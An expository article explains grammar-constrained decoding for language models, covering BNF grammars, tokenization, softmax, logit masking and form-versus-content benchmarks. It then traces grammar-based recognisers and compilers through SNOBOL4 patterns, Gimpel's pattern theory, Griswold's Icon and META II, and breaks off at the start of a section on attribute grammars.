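# Grammar-constrained decoding and SNOBOL-style pattern matching: what a fixed grammar can guarantee about a language model's output

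## What a grammar specifies and how a language model produces text

Grammar-constrained decoding makes a language model's output follow a fixed set of rules, called a grammar, which usually describes a data format or a programming language. A language model generates text in small pieces called tokens. Before each new token, a separate program excludes every candidate that would break the rules, and the next token is chosen from the rest according to the model's probabilities. A person writes the grammar, or a program derives it from a specification, rather than it being learned through training.

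Grammar-constrained decoding is useful mainly when other software has to read the model's output. OpenAI announced it for developers in August 2024 in *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API*, and Anthropic's developer documentation page *Structured outputs* describes the same approach for its Claude models. Decades earlier, programmers used grammars in SNOBOL4, a string-processing language of the 1960s and 1970s, to recognise strings, drive interpreters and generate sentences. Today's decoders use a similar mechanism, but that is not evidence that they descend from those programs.

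### A grammar and its language

In computer science a language is simply a set of strings. Most of the interesting ones are infinite, so nobody can list their members, and a grammar is the usual finite substitute. Backus-Naur Form, or BNF, is a notation for writing grammars. John Backus proposed it in 1959 for the programming language now known as ALGOL 58, and Peter Naur adapted it for the report on ALGOL 60. Here is a small BNF grammar for nested lists of four letters:

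```
<element> ::= A | B | C | D
<member>  ::= <element> | <ntuple>
<list>    ::= <member> | <member>,<list>
<ntuple>  ::= (<list>)
```

Each line is a rule. The name in angle brackets on the left is a nonterminal, which stands for the class of strings that the rule defines. The sign `::=` means "is defined as", and vertical bars separate alternatives. Any other character on the right that is outside angle brackets is a terminal, which appears unchanged in the final string. So an element is one of the letters A to D, and a member is either an element or an ntuple. A list is either a single member or a member followed by a comma and another list. An ntuple is a list in parentheses.

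One nonterminal serves as the goal, the class that the whole grammar is there to describe. With ntuple as the goal, seven replacements lead to the string (A,C):

```
<ntuple>
(<list>)               the only alternative for ntuple
(<member>,<list>)      second alternative for list
(<element>,<list>)     first alternative for member
(A,<list>)             first alternative for element
(A,<member>)           first alternative for list
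(A,<element>)          first alternative for member
(A,C)                  third alternative for element
```

The second replacement matters most because it requires a comma and at least one more member. The other alternative would have limited the ntuple to a single member, as in (A) or ((B,C)).

The language of the grammar is the set of all complete strings that such derivations can reach. It includes (B), (B,B,C,D) and (A,(B,C)). It excludes () because every list has at least one member, (A,) because a comma must be followed by another list, and A,C because without parentheses it is a list but not an ntuple. The language is infinite because member refers to ntuple, ntuple to list, and list back to member, so a derivation can repeat this cycle any number of times before ending it with element.

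*Attention Meets Reachability* (Alpay and Senturk, 2026) gives the standard formal definition of a context-free grammar, the kind that BNF expresses. Such a grammar consists of a finite set N of nonterminals, a finite set Σ of terminals, a finite set P of productions and a start symbol S from N. In the list grammar, N has four members and Σ has seven (the letters, the comma and the two parentheses). P has nine, since each alternative counts as a separate production, and S is ntuple. "Context-free" means that a production applies to its nonterminal regardless of the symbols around it. The nine productions allow a letter to appear twice, so (A,A) and (A,C) are both valid ntuples.

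A grammar describes a language and contains no instructions. A generator can use the same four rules to build strings, and a program called a recogniser can use them to check whether a given string belongs to the language. SNOBOL4 programmers could translate the rules into a recogniser almost line by line.

### How a language model writes

A language model reads and writes text in units called tokens rather than in single characters. A tokenizer cuts raw text into these tokens (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026, *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*), and the fixed list of all of them is the vocabulary. A common way to build a vocabulary is byte-pair encoding, which starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of adjacent units into a new unit. *Large Language Models* (Baptista, Stuart and Tran, 2026) gives the example of the string abcababc. The most common pair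 is ab, and replacing it with d gives dcddc. The most common pair is then dc, and replacing it with e gives ede. These two merges shorten the text from eight units to three and expand the vocabulary from three units to five.

Real vocabularies are much larger. *Incremental BPE Tokenization* (2026) lists 151,643 tokens for Qwen 3, 200,000 for Llama 4 and 262,144 for Gemma 3, all 2025 models. As a result, tokens don't always match a grammar's terminals. The string `(A,C)` has five terminals, but a vocabulary may well contain `(A` and `,C` as single tokens, in which case three tokens can spell it. Any program that applies a grammar to a model's tokens has to handle this mismatch.

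Given the text so far, the model computes one number for every token in its vocabulary. These scores, the logits, can be positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

```
p(k) = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + ... + exp(z_V))
```

Here z_k is the logit of token k and V is the size of the vocabulary. The exponential makes every term positive, and the division makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the text so far is `(A` and the vocabulary has only four tokens: the comma with a logit of 2, the closing parenthesis with 1, the word "and" with 1, and the full stop with 0. Softmax gives the comma a probability of 0.53, the closing parenthesis and the word "and" 0.20 each, and the full stop 0.07.

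A sampling program then picks a token. It can take the most probable one every time (greedy decoding) or draw at random in proportion to the probabilities. The program can make the draw more or less random by dividing all the logits by a number called the temperature before the softmax. At a temperature of 0.5, the comma's probability in the example rises from 0.53 to 0.78. The program appends the chosen token to the text, the model computes new logits from the longer text, and the cycle repeats until the program picks a special token that marks the end.

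Two features of this procedure prevent a model from guaranteeing valid output on its own. First, the exponential of a finite number is never zero, so every token keeps some probability at every step, including tokens that would make the string invalid. Second, the probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given those before it, so small risks accumulate. If a model had a 99.9% chance of choosing a valid token at each of 1,000 steps, it would get through all of them only about 37% of the time. Actual models don't spread their errors so evenly, but the example shows why even a low error rate per step can be too high for a long output.

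### A layer that nobody trained

The logits come out of the model's weights, the numbers that training has set. Grammar-constrained decoding leaves the weights as they are. At each step a program outside the model takes the logits and, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes, lets the allowed tokens keep theirs and sets all others to minus infinity before the softmax. The exponential of minus infinity is zero, so the forbidden tokens end up with no probability at all. In the example, "and" and the full stop drop out, the comma rises to 0.73 and the closing parenthesis to 0.27. (Working out which tokens to forbid is the hard part, and has a history of its own.)

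In this sense, the grammar is a non-learned output layer. It is the last stage between the model and the text, and it consists of written rules rather than trained weights like the stages before it. It affects the model only through the text. Once the comma is in place, the model computes the same next logits as it would if it had produced the comma without the grammar.

Alpay and Senturk prove that every finished output of such a decoder belongs to the grammar's language. The program allows a token only if the resulting text can still be completed to a string in the language, and it allows the end marker only when the text is already such a string. The guarantee covers only finished outputs, because an output that reaches a length limit may break off in the middle of a string.

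The proof does not depend on how good the model is. The theorem would hold even for a model with random weights, which would produce well-formed but meaningless text.

Asking for a format in the prompt, or training the model to follow it, makes valid output more likely but doesn't guarantee it. On OpenAI's own benchmark of complicated formats, its August 2024 model scored 93% with training alone and 100% with constrained decoding added. Checking each finished answer and retrying after a failure keeps invalid answers from getting through, but each retry requires another whole generation, and no fixed number of attempts is sure to be enough. Constrained decoding instead blocks invalid tokens before they are output.

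### Form and content

Suppose four people, A to D, took a test, and someone asks a model which of them passed. The model answers (A,C). Form is what a program can check from the string and the rules alone, so a recogniser for the list grammar can confirm from these five characters that the answer is an ntuple. Content is whether what the string says is true, suitable or intended. The recogniser can't check whether A passed, because that depends on the test results, which aren't in the grammar's four rules.

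Fitting the grammar is neither necessary nor sufficient for an answer to be true. If A failed, (A,C) fits the grammar but is false. If A and C both passed, the sentence "A and C passed" is true, but the grammar excludes it. The problem is worse if all four failed, because the natural answer would be an empty pair of parentheses, which the grammar doesn't allow. A decoder bound to this grammar would then have to list at least one person as having passed, so every finished answer it could produce would be false.

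The grammar does contain some information about the test, since it rules out (E) because its author knew that no E took the test. An author who also knew the results could write a grammar whose only string is (A,C). The decoder would then give the right answer every time, and there would be no reason to use a model.

The formats that companies use have the same gap. The most common is JSON, a text notation for data in named fields, combined with a schema that specifies which fields a document must have and what type of value belongs in each. Google's *Structured outputs* documentation for its Gemini models advises developers to validate the values and to prepare for "schema-compliant but semantically incorrect outputs".

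*The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap between satisfying a schema and giving correct values. It gave 21 models a text, a question and a schema, and compared every value in the answer with a verified one. The models worked from the prompt, without a grammar to constrain them, but still mostly got the form right. The top-ranked model, GPT-5.4, satisfied the schema in 99.3% of cases by the benchmark's weighted average. It got 79.8% of the individual values exactly right, and 46.9% of the answers right in every field. Some of the shortfall comes from wording, because the exact measure counts "United States" as wrong where the reference has "American". On a measure that allows partial matches, the same model scored 86.9%. But wording can't account for all of the shortfall. On transcripts of meetings, the best exact score of any model was 23.7%.

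*Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (Chavan, 2026) reports a smaller experiment that ran five small models on 14 tasks, with and without constrained decoding, and scored form and content separately. Without the constraint, the two models weakest on form produced valid output on 11 of the 14 tasks. With it, all five models produced valid output on all 14. Content scores mostly rose too, and the receipt task shows how correcting the form can raise them. Two models had written prices as text, in quotation marks, where the schema required numbers. Under the constraint they wrote numbers, and the numbers were correct. The models had already read the receipt correctly, so only the notation needed fixing.

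The constraint did not help when the model had misunderstood the task. One task required two actions, a web search and an email. The smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, requested only the search, with or without the constraint, and the output was valid because the schema required at least one action. A slightly larger model, Llama-3.2-1B, requested both under one of the constrained decoders. The body of its email was "1. 2. 3. 4. 5.", but the output received full marks because the scoring program checked whether the required fields were present.

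## 1962–1978: recognising text with SNOBOL4 patterns

SNOBOL was a programming language for processing strings. David Farber, Ralph Griswold and Ivan Polonsky began work on it at Bell Telephone Laboratories in 1962. Its main operation was pattern matching, in which a programmer describes a kind of string and the system searches a text, called the subject, for an instance of it. In the early versions, a pattern was a sequence of simple parts. Griswold (1982), in *The Control of Searching and Backtracking in String Pattern Matching*, lists four kinds: a particular string, any string of a given length, any string at all, and any string with balanced parentheses. Programmers could not write "either this or that" inside a pattern, and patterns stayed fixed while the program ran.

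SNOBOL4, whose first manual came out in 1968, removed both limits. Its patterns are values, like numbers or strings, so a program can build one while it runs, store it in a variable and use it as part of a larger pattern. Programs combine patterns mainly by concatenation and alternation. Concatenation, written by placing two patterns side by side, matches the first and then the second. Alternation, written with a vertical bar between the patterns, matches either one. BNF combines its symbols in the same two ways, so its rules translate directly into SNOBOL4 patterns.

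### From rules to patterns

Griswold (1975), in *String and List Processing in SNOBOL4*, translates the list grammar of the previous section like this:

```
ELEMENT = 'A' | 'B' | 'C' | 'D'
MEMBER  = ELEMENT | *NTUPLE
LIST    = MEMBER | MEMBER ',' *LIST
NTUPLE  = '(' LIST ')'
```

Terminals have become quoted strings and nonterminals have become variables. The only real additions are the asterisks before NTUPLE and the second LIST.

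The asterisks are needed because, unlike the rules of a grammar, these four lines are instructions that run one after another, and each builds a pattern from the values its variables have at that moment. When the second line runs, NTUPLE has no pattern yet, and a SNOBOL4 variable without a value holds the empty string. Without the asterisks, MEMBER would match a letter or nothing, and LIST would match a member with or without a comma after it. The resulting recogniser would accept (A,) and reject (A,C).

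An asterisk creates an unevaluated expression. The system stores only the reference and looks up its value during matching, by which time all four patterns exist. LIST can therefore contain itself, as the grammar's rule for lists does. Reordering the lines would change which references need an asterisk, but at least one always does, because MEMBER, LIST and NTUPLE refer to each other in a circle. Programmers could also put asterisks everywhere, which saved memory because a plain reference copies the whole earlier pattern into the new one, while an unevaluated expression takes up hardly any space.

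### One match, step by step

During a match the system keeps a cursor, which marks a position between characters. The string (A,C) has six such positions:

```
  ( A , C )
 0 1 2 3 4 5
```

The full recogniser adds a condition at each end:

```
GOAL = POS(0) NTUPLE RPOS(0)
```

POS(0) succeeds only if the cursor is at position 0, and RPOS(0) only if it is zero characters from the right-hand end. Neither of them moves the cursor. Applied to (A,C), GOAL goes through these steps, with the cursor position at the start of each step on the left:

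```
0   POS(0) succeeds, and '(' matches
1   LIST tries MEMBER alone, which matches A
2   ')' fails, because the next character is a comma
1   MEMBER has other alternatives: 'B', 'C', 'D' and *NTUPLE all fail
1   LIST tries MEMBER ',' *LIST, and MEMBER matches A again
2   ',' matches
3   *LIST brings in the LIST pattern, whose MEMBER matches C
4   ')' matches
5   RPOS(0) succeeds
```

The failure at the comma shows how backtracking works. The matcher correctly reads A as a member but wrongly treats it as the whole list, and the error appears only when it looks for the closing parenthesis. It then returns to its most recent choice with untried alternatives, moves the cursor back to where that choice began, and tries the next alternative. If no alternatives remain, the match fails.

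The matcher reads A twice in this example, and nesting multiplies the repetition. In ((A,C),C) it reads the inner A four times, and with ten levels of parentheses nested in this way it would read the innermost A 1,024 times. This kind of cost was a known danger. As Griswold recalls, an older string language called COMIT had left backtracking out of its pattern matching because of concerns about exponential running times. For the list grammar a small change is enough:

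```
LIST = MEMBER ('' | ',' *LIST)
```

This version describes the same strings, but it reads the member once and only then decides whether a comma follows.

POS(0) and RPOS(0) are needed because SNOBOL4 normally searches for a match anywhere in the subject. It tries position 0 first, then position 1 if that fails, and so on. Griswold (1981), in *Models of String Pattern Matching*, points out that this is equivalent to putting a component that matches any string in front of the pattern. NTUPLE alone would succeed on A,(B) because that string contains (B). POS(0) rules out the later starting points. RPOS(0) requires the match to finish at the end of the subject. Without it, (A,C)) would pass because its first five characters are an ntuple.

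GOAL can only test complete strings. It fails on both `(A,` and `A,C`, although adding `C)` to the first makes it a valid ntuple and nothing added to the end of the second can. The constrained decoders of the previous section depend on this distinction between prefixes that can be completed and those that can't, but the matcher doesn't need it. A wrong guess about which alternative applies also only slows the matcher down, because the whole subject string is already there and doesn't change.

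Even for finished strings, the result is only a yes or a no. "Recognition is not parsing", as *String and List Processing in SNOBOL4* puts it. GOAL establishes that (A,C) is an ntuple but doesn't report that its members are A and C, even though the matcher had to identify them in the process. To recover the structure, programmers had to attach actions to parts of a pattern.

### Where patterns and grammars differ

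The order of the two alternatives for a list doesn't affect the language a BNF grammar defines, but it can change what a SNOBOL4 pattern matches. If a program applies LIST to `A,C` without RPOS(0), the match stops after A, because the alternative for a single member comes first and succeeds. With the alternatives swapped, LIST matches all three characters. Similarly, a number pattern that lists integers before decimals matches only the 3 in 3.14.

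Anchoring the pattern at both ends removes this effect. The matcher then backtracks until some combination of alternatives reaches the end of the string or none is left, so the order affects only how long the search takes.

Left recursion is a more serious difference. A rule is left-recursive if one of its alternatives begins with the nonterminal that the rule defines. A list can just as well be a list followed by a comma and a member:

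```
<list> ::= <list>,<member> | <member>
```

As a piece of BNF this is equivalent to the original rule. The corresponding pattern is

```
LIST = *LIST ',' *MEMBER | *MEMBER
```

and to match it, the matcher must first match LIST at the same cursor position, for which it must first match LIST, and so on. It never gets as far as the alternative that would let it out. Each round also stores some information, so eventually the program runs out of memory.

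SNOBOL4's default mode, quickscan, usually prevents this. It uses heuristics to abandon a line of search when too few characters remain for it to succeed. These heuristics need a minimum length for every component, but an unevaluated expression may not have a value yet, so quickscan assumes that every such expression matches at least one character. Gimpel (1986), in *Algorithms in SNOBOL4*, a reprint of a 1976 book, explains how this breaks the loop. Before the matcher enters `*LIST`, it reserves enough characters at the end of the subject for whatever follows. Here that is a comma and a member, which need at least two characters. If the subject is `A,C`, this leaves one character for the inner LIST. That is too few to reserve another two, so the matcher skips a further `*LIST` and tries `*MEMBER`, which matches A. The outer LIST then matches the comma and the C.

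The trouble is that an unevaluated expression may legitimately match the empty string. One of Gimpel's examples is a pattern that looks for two neighbouring characters in the wrong alphabetical order:

```
(LEN(1) $ X) (LEN(1) $ Y) *LGT(X,Y)
```

LEN(1) matches any single character, and the dollar sign stores that character in a variable. LGT(X,Y) succeeds if X comes later in the alphabet than Y, and it uses up no characters. So the pattern needs two characters, but quickscan counts three. With quickscan, the pattern matches CB in ACBD but not in ACB, where nothing follows the B.

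Grammars run into the same problem whenever a nonterminal can be empty. To make the list patterns accept `()`, an author might define `BODY = '' | LIST` and `NTUPLE = '(' *BODY ')'`, but quickscan would still reject it because it would require an ntuple to have at least three characters. For patterns translated from BNF, the heuristics can make the matcher miss a valid string but can't make it accept an invalid one, because they only cut the search short.

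Programmers could turn the heuristics off by switching to a mode called fullscan, but then left-recursive patterns overflowed again. *String and List Processing in SNOBOL4* recommends changing from one mode to the other "in hope that the problem will go away", and reformulating the pattern if it doesn't. Reformulating is easy for a list, because the original version of LIST recurses at its right-hand end, after the matcher has moved past a member and a comma.

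In practice the wrong rejections seem to have been rare. Griswold's 1982 report describes a test of ten SNOBOL4 programs, all of which gave the same results with the heuristics on and off. A larger sample of 400 programs contained only three references to the switch between the modes. The test is weaker evidence than it looks, because all ten programs were designed for quickscan, and their programmers had presumably rewritten any pattern that it broke. But the benefit was small too. The heuristics made the ten programs faster by an average of 7.6% under one implementation of SNOBOL4 and 2.9% under another. A third implementation, MACRO SPITBOL, had no such heuristics and was still widely used.

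### Gimpel's theory of patterns

James Gimpel's 1973 paper, *A theory of discrete patterns and their implementation in SNOBOL4*, gives a mathematical account of patterns. It shows that a pattern is "a generalization of a formal language" rather than simply a set of strings, because order and context affect what a pattern does. Gimpel's book develops the theory in detail.

In the book's version, a pattern is a function. Its input is a cursor, meaning a subject together with a position in it. Its output is a sequence of positions in the same subject: all the places where the match could end, in the order in which the matcher would try them. An empty sequence means failure. If (c)P stands for the output of pattern P at cursor c, the two basic operations are

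```
(c)(P | Q) = (c)P followed by (c)Q
(c)(P Q)   = (c1)Q followed by (c2)Q, and so on,
             where (c)P = [c1, c2, ...]
```

Alternation joins two patterns' sequences of cursor positions end to end, and concatenation applies the second pattern at every position the first one produced. For the subject ABCDEF with the cursor at 2, the pattern `'CDE' | 'C'` gives [5, 3]. If LEN(1) follows it, the result is [6, 4].

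In this notation, LIST turns position 1 into [2, 4] in the earlier trace on (A,C). The closing parenthesis fails at 2, so the matcher backtracks by taking the next item in the sequence, 4, which the parenthesis turns into 5.

Describing a pattern as a set of strings leaves out the order of its results and their dependence on position. POS(0) and POS(1) both match only the empty string, so they would be equal as sets of strings, but they never succeed at the same position. For sets of strings, P(Q | R) always equals PQ | PR, but for patterns the two can produce their results in different orders. If P is `LEN(1) | LEN(2)`, Q is the empty string and R is `LEN(2)`, then matching against ABCD from position 0 gives the end positions [1, 3, 2, 4] for P(Q | R) and [1, 2, 3, 4] for PQ | PR.

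A pattern still defines a language, which is the set of all strings it can match from position 0 to the end. GOAL uses POS(0) and RPOS(0) to require such a match. Many different patterns can define the same language, as the two orderings of LIST do.

Gimpel's theory also gives quickscan's treatment of left recursion a better justification than convenience. Consider the pattern

```
P = *P 'A' | 'B'
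```

as an equation to solve for P. It has more than one solution, including a useless one that aborts every match. Gimpel proves that there is exactly one solution that always gives a finite sequence and never aborts. That solution matches a B followed by any number of As, longest first, and it's the one that quickscan produces. The rewritten rule is thus not quite the same pattern as the original. On `A,C`, the left-recursive LIST gives [3, 1], and the original gives [1, 3].

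Patterns can also describe languages that BNF cannot. An example is the language of ABC, AABBCC, AAABBBCCC and so on, where the three letters occur equally often. A BNF rule can keep two counts equal by adding an A on the left and a B on the right each time it applies, but no BNF grammar can do this for three. *String and List Processing in SNOBOL4* gives this pattern as the solution to an exercise (the plus sign continues the line above it):

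```
ANBNCN = POS(0) SPAN('A') @A SPAN('B') @B SPAN('C') @C
+        RPOS(0) *(EQ(B - A,A) EQ(C - B,A))
```

SPAN('A') matches an unbroken run of As, and `@A` stores the cursor position after the run in a variable, also called A. For AABBCC the three stored positions are 2, 4 and 6. The final component checks by subtraction that the run of Bs (4 − 2) and the run of Cs (6 − 4) are each as long as the run of As. This check uses no characters and comes at the end of the string, where none are left, so the pattern needs fullscan. Under the one-character assumption, the matcher would reject every valid string.

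An unevaluated expression can contain any SNOBOL4 calculation, including a call to a function the programmer has written, so there is no fixed limit to what a pattern can test. But ANBNCN is a small program, and a reader has to work through its arithmetic to find out which strings it accepts, whereas the BNF rules for lists show this directly.

### Griswold's case against patterns

By 1978 Griswold, one of SNOBOL's designers, had concluded that a string-processing language would be better off without patterns. Griswold (1978), in *An Alternative to the Concept of "Pattern" in String Processing*, still counts the natural description of languages among their advantages, but sets eight problems against five advantages. Some concern the matching itself: its algorithm is hard to understand, it backtracks unnecessarily with little control for the programmer, and nobody can add new matching procedures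 to it. Others concern the programs that result. The vocabulary is too large, programmers confuse building a pattern with applying it, building patterns at run time is inefficient, and programs that rely on them are hard to structure well. The remaining problem is that SNOBOL4 is in effect two languages. Suppose a program has to check whether the first comma in a string is at least K characters from the start. The pattern language can find the comma but can't do the arithmetic, and the rest of SNOBOL4 can do the arithmetic but has no facilities for finding the comma. Griswold and Hanson, in *An Alternative to the Use of Patterns in String Processing* (1980), add an example of wasted backtracking, a pattern for words such as "reformer" and "transports":

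```
('re' | 'trans') ('form' | 'port') ('er' | 's')
```

On "reforming", the matcher gets through "reform" and then finds neither "er" nor "s". It goes back and tries "port" where it has just found "form", which can't succeed.

Griswold's proposed replacement was Icon, a new language that keeps backtracking but drops patterns. In Icon, an ordinary expression can produce several values, and if one makes the surrounding expression fail, the system tries the next. For example, `find("abc", "aabcabcaabc")` can produce the positions 2, 5 and 9 (Icon counts from 1). The comparison `find("abc", "aabcabcaabc") > 5` therefore succeeds, because the system tries 9 after 2 and 5 fail. Searching and arithmetic are now part of the same language. Griswold's 1982 report describes one experiment with a SNOBOL4 program translated mechanically into Icon. Replacing its SNOBOL4-style patterns with Icon's own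 control structures made it run nearly ten times as fast. An Icon programmer can turn a grammar into a recogniser by writing one procedure for each nonterminal. Recursion doesn't need SNOBOL4's asterisk, because a procedure looks up the others only when it calls them.

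## 1961–1976: interpreters and compilers driven by a grammar

A programmer can translate the BNF rules of a language almost line by line into a SNOBOL4 recogniser, a program that checks whether a text follows those rules. This doesn't support the common claim that BNF can be turned almost directly into an interpreter, because an interpreter must also carry out the calculations or instructions in the text. *SNOBOL4*, a set of lecture slides by Mitchell (2022), shows a recogniser for arithmetic expressions. It prints "OK!" for `3*(4+5)` and "Nope!" for `(x+3)*`, but doesn't calculate the value of the first expression, 27.

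In *String and List Processing in SNOBOL4*, Griswold calls it a common mistake to think that parsers, translators and compilers follow naturally from recognisers, and adds that patterns derived from grammars are "of little use in such problems". A year later, Gimpel quotes this remark and sets out to show the opposite with a working compiler made of patterns. (A compiler translates a program into another language, usually machine instructions, while an interpreter carries it out directly.) Griswold and Gimpel disagree less than it seems, because Gimpel's patterns contain a good deal that isn't in the grammar.

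### Adding meaning to a pattern

The first addition is assignment during a match, which SNOBOL4 offers in two forms. Conditional assignment, written with a dot, stores the text a component matched, but only after the whole match succeeds. Immediate assignment, written with a dollar sign, stores the text as soon as the component matches, even if the whole match later fails.

Some patterns need the immediate form. Griswold's example is a text editor's search-and-replace command such as `/PROGRAMMING/CODING/`, in which the user may choose any character as the separator. This pattern takes the command apart:

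```
LEN(1) $ D BREAK(*D) . SEARCH LEN(1) BREAK(*D) . REPLACE
```

The pattern assigns the first character to D, and `BREAK(*D)` then matches everything up to the next occurrence of that character. The matcher can't continue until D has a value, so a conditional assignment would come too late. The pattern can assign the other two strings at the end of the match.

Assignment isn't enough for an interpreter, because a variable holds only one value. If a pattern for sums stores each number in N, matching 2+3 leaves only the 3 in N. The second addition to the pattern is therefore a function call, which can use each number before the next one replaces it. The complete interpreter for sums below uses the rule that a sum is either a number or a number followed by a plus sign and another sum. The letters in the left margin are not part of the program; G marks lines that state or apply the grammar,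 and M marks lines that specify the meaning.

```
M            DEFINE('ADD()')               :(START)
M   ADD      TOTAL = TOTAL + N
M            ADD = .DUMMY                  :(NRETURN)
G   START    NUMBER = SPAN('0123456789')
M   +                 . N  '' . *ADD()
G            SUM = NUMBER | NUMBER '+' *SUM
G            GOAL = POS(0) SUM RPOS(0)
M            TOTAL = 0
G            '2+3' GOAL                    :F(END)
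M            OUTPUT = TOTAL
    END
```

The fifth line stores the number in N, then matches the empty string and "assigns" it to whatever ADD returns. The second assignment is there only to call ADD, which adds N to the total and returns the name of a variable, DUMMY, that nothing else uses.

During the match, the system keeps a list of pending assignments. It first tries a number alone, which matches the 2 and puts two entries on the list: store 2 in N, and call ADD. RPOS(0) then fails because a plus sign follows, so the matcher backtracks and removes both entries. The second alternative matches the whole string and leaves four entries: store 2, call ADD, store 3, call ADD. The system carries them out in order only after the match succeeds, and the total goes from 0 to 2 to 5.

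The claim about BNF holds for the lines marked G. Removing the M lines would leave an ordinary recogniser, and changing them would alter what the program does with the strings it accepts, but not which strings it accepts. If the total started at 1 and ADD multiplied, the answer to 2+3 would be 6. The grammar allows this because it only requires the plus sign to stand between two numbers.

### When an action runs too early

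Replacing the two dots in the fifth line with dollar signs makes both assignments immediate. The program still accepts 2+3, but it goes through these steps:

```
SUM tries NUMBER alone, which matches 2        total 2
RPOS(0) fails, because a plus sign follows     total 2
SUM tries NUMBER '+' *SUM and matches 2 again  total 4
'+' matches, and the inner SUM matches 3       total 7
RPOS(0) succeeds                               total 7
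```

The program prints 7. Backtracking moved the cursor back to the start of the string but left the total unchanged, so the program counted the 2 twice.

Factoring the rule so that the matcher reads each number only once, as in `SUM = NUMBER ('' | '+' *SUM)`, brings the answer back to 5 but doesn't help with invalid input. On `2+` the match fails, as it should, but by then the total is 2. A program can reset a total, but it would be harder to undo an action that printed a line or wrote an instruction into a compiled program.

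Programmers could also exploit the fact that immediate effects survive a failure. Griswold gives a pattern for finding the last blank in a string:

```
NEXTBL = BREAK(' ') @L SPAN(' ') *NEXTBL
```

It finds a blank, stores the blank's position in L and calls itself to find the next one. The match always fails because the blanks eventually run out, so its only result is the last position stored in L.

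Other functions have to run during the match because their result affects whether the string is valid. In the programming language Fortran, `A(3) = 17` is correct only if the program has declared A as an array, and BNF can't express that condition. Gimpel handles it with the pattern `ID $ X *ATEST(X)`, which matches an identifier and immediately looks it up in a table of declarations. Programmers often called such functions semantic routines, but Gimpel considers them syntactic because they help decide what belongs to the language. He reserves "semantic" for functions with a further effect, such as producing code. By this standard ATEST is syntactic, because the declarations it checks are also in the program text, while ADD is semantic.

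### Gimpel's compiler

Gimpel's program L_ONE compiles a small language of assignment statements with addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and negation. It takes up about a page. The rule for expressions shows how closely the patterns follow the BNF:

```
<E> ::= <E>+<TERM> | <E>-<TERM> | <TERM>

E = *E '+' TERM S('ADD') | *E '-' TERM S('SUB') | TERM
```

The rule supplies everything in the pattern except the two calls of S. S builds the same construction as in the sum interpreter, an empty string with a conditional assignment that calls a function. Gimpel credits the method to M. J. Rochkind, a colleague at Bell Laboratories, and admits that it uses conditional assignment in a way "completely unintended by the originators of the language".

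The functions communicate through a stack, a list from which a program always removes the most recently added item first. Each name or number that the pattern matches goes onto the stack, and each operation takes its operands off and puts the location of its result back. For the statement A=B-C*D the compiler does the following:

| Action | Instructions written | Stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Push the four names | none | A, B, C, D |
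| MUL | LOAD C; MUL D; STORE TEMP1 | A, B, TEMP1 |
| SUB | LOAD B; SUB TEMP1; STORE TEMP2 | A, TEMP2 |
| ASGN | LOAD TEMP2; STORE A | empty |

The multiplication comes first because in the grammar a product is part of a difference, so the pattern for the product finishes earlier. The instructions are correct but wasteful, since the program stores TEMP2 and immediately loads it again.

Gimpel warns readers against concluding that compilers for full languages are just as cheap. PL/I, a large IBM language of the time, lets programmers declare a variable after they have used it, so a compiler that writes instructions as it goes may not yet know what a name refers to. For a somewhat richer language, with arrays and conditional statements, Gimpel therefore works in stages. The patterns first turn each statement into a tree, written as a string in which every operator comes before its operands.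 `IF A(I) > 6 THEN I = 2` becomes

```
IFTHEN:2,>:2,REF:2,A,I,6,=:2,I,2
```

where the number after each colon says how many operands follow. Here the patterns do parse, which answers part of Griswold's objection. They need only two kinds of action for it, one that puts a piece of text on the stack and one that combines the top pieces into a larger tree.

A separate function then translates the tree. Before writing that function, Gimpel had to settle several questions that the grammar leaves open. A name followed by parentheses could be an array or a function call, and Gimpel chose to always treat it as an array. A plus sign could mean integer or floating-point addition, which are different machine instructions. Gimpel adopted the Fortran convention that names beginning with I through N stand for integers and all others for real numbers, so I+1 and X+1 compile to different instructions even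 though their trees have the same shape.

Griswold was right about patterns that contain only the grammar, and Gimpel showed that the additions can be short and regular. They stay short only if the language is simple. Gimpel also regards parsing as only one part of compiling, and by no means the main part.

### Output instructions inside the rules

The idea of a grammar-driven compiler is older than SNOBOL4. Edgar Irons described such a system in *A syntax directed compiler for ALGOL 60* (1961), and noted in the abstract that a compiler also defines its source language in terms of its target language. On this view, the meaning of a statement is the instructions the compiler produces for it.

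Schorre, in *META II* (1964), put those instructions into the grammar itself. META II is a language for writing compilers, developed at the University of California, Los Angeles, and these three rules compile sums and products:

```
EX3 = .ID .OUT('LD ' *) / '(' EX1 ')' .,
EX2 = EX3 $ ('*' EX3 .OUT('MLT')) .,
EX1 = EX2 $ ('+' EX2 .OUT('ADD')) .,
```

A slash separates alternatives, `.ID` matches an identifier, and `.,` ends a rule. The dollar sign has nothing to do with SNOBOL4's and means "any number of times". Each `.OUT` writes an instruction, and the asterisk inside the first one stands for the identifier just read. For A+B*C the output is

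```
LD  A
LD  B
LD  C
MLT
ADD
```

LD puts a value on a stack, and MLT and ADD replace the top two values with their product or sum. The grammar determines the order of these instructions, because a product has to be complete before the sum that contains it. But Schorre chose the word ADD. If he had written SUB instead, the compiler would accept the same expressions but produce code that subtracts. The compiler outputs ADD only as text, and a separate program, an interpreter for the IBM 1401 computer, performs the addition.

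Unlike L_ONE, a META II compiler writes its output immediately, by punching cards, which is safe because it doesn't backtrack. Schorre factored the rules so that the alternatives begin with different symbols. A wrong alternative therefore fails on its first symbol, before producing any output. If something is missing later in a rule, the compiler stops with an error. Schorre also considered a version that would save its place in both the input and the output and return to both after a failure. This would handle more languages and often allow simpler rules, but Schorre noted that it would also slow analysis and make the rules harder to check. Without backtracking, a programmer can tell whether the rules work by reading them, without tracing numerous examples.

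META II could compile a description of itself, written as seven rules in its own notation. Schorre wrote the first version of the compiler by hand and ran it on these rules. It produced the same program, except for one redundant instruction that he had forgotten to include in the handwritten version. But the rules contain output instructions as well as syntax, so the compiler reproduced a meaning that Schorre had already supplied.

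### Values instead of actions

Donald Knuth's attribute grammars, published in 1968, attach formulas to the rules where META II has instructions. Each nonterminal has one or more attributes, which are values that the formulas define. For sums a single attribute is enough (the mark in `sum'` distinguishes the inner sum from the outer one):

```
<sum> ::= <number>         value(sum) = value(number)
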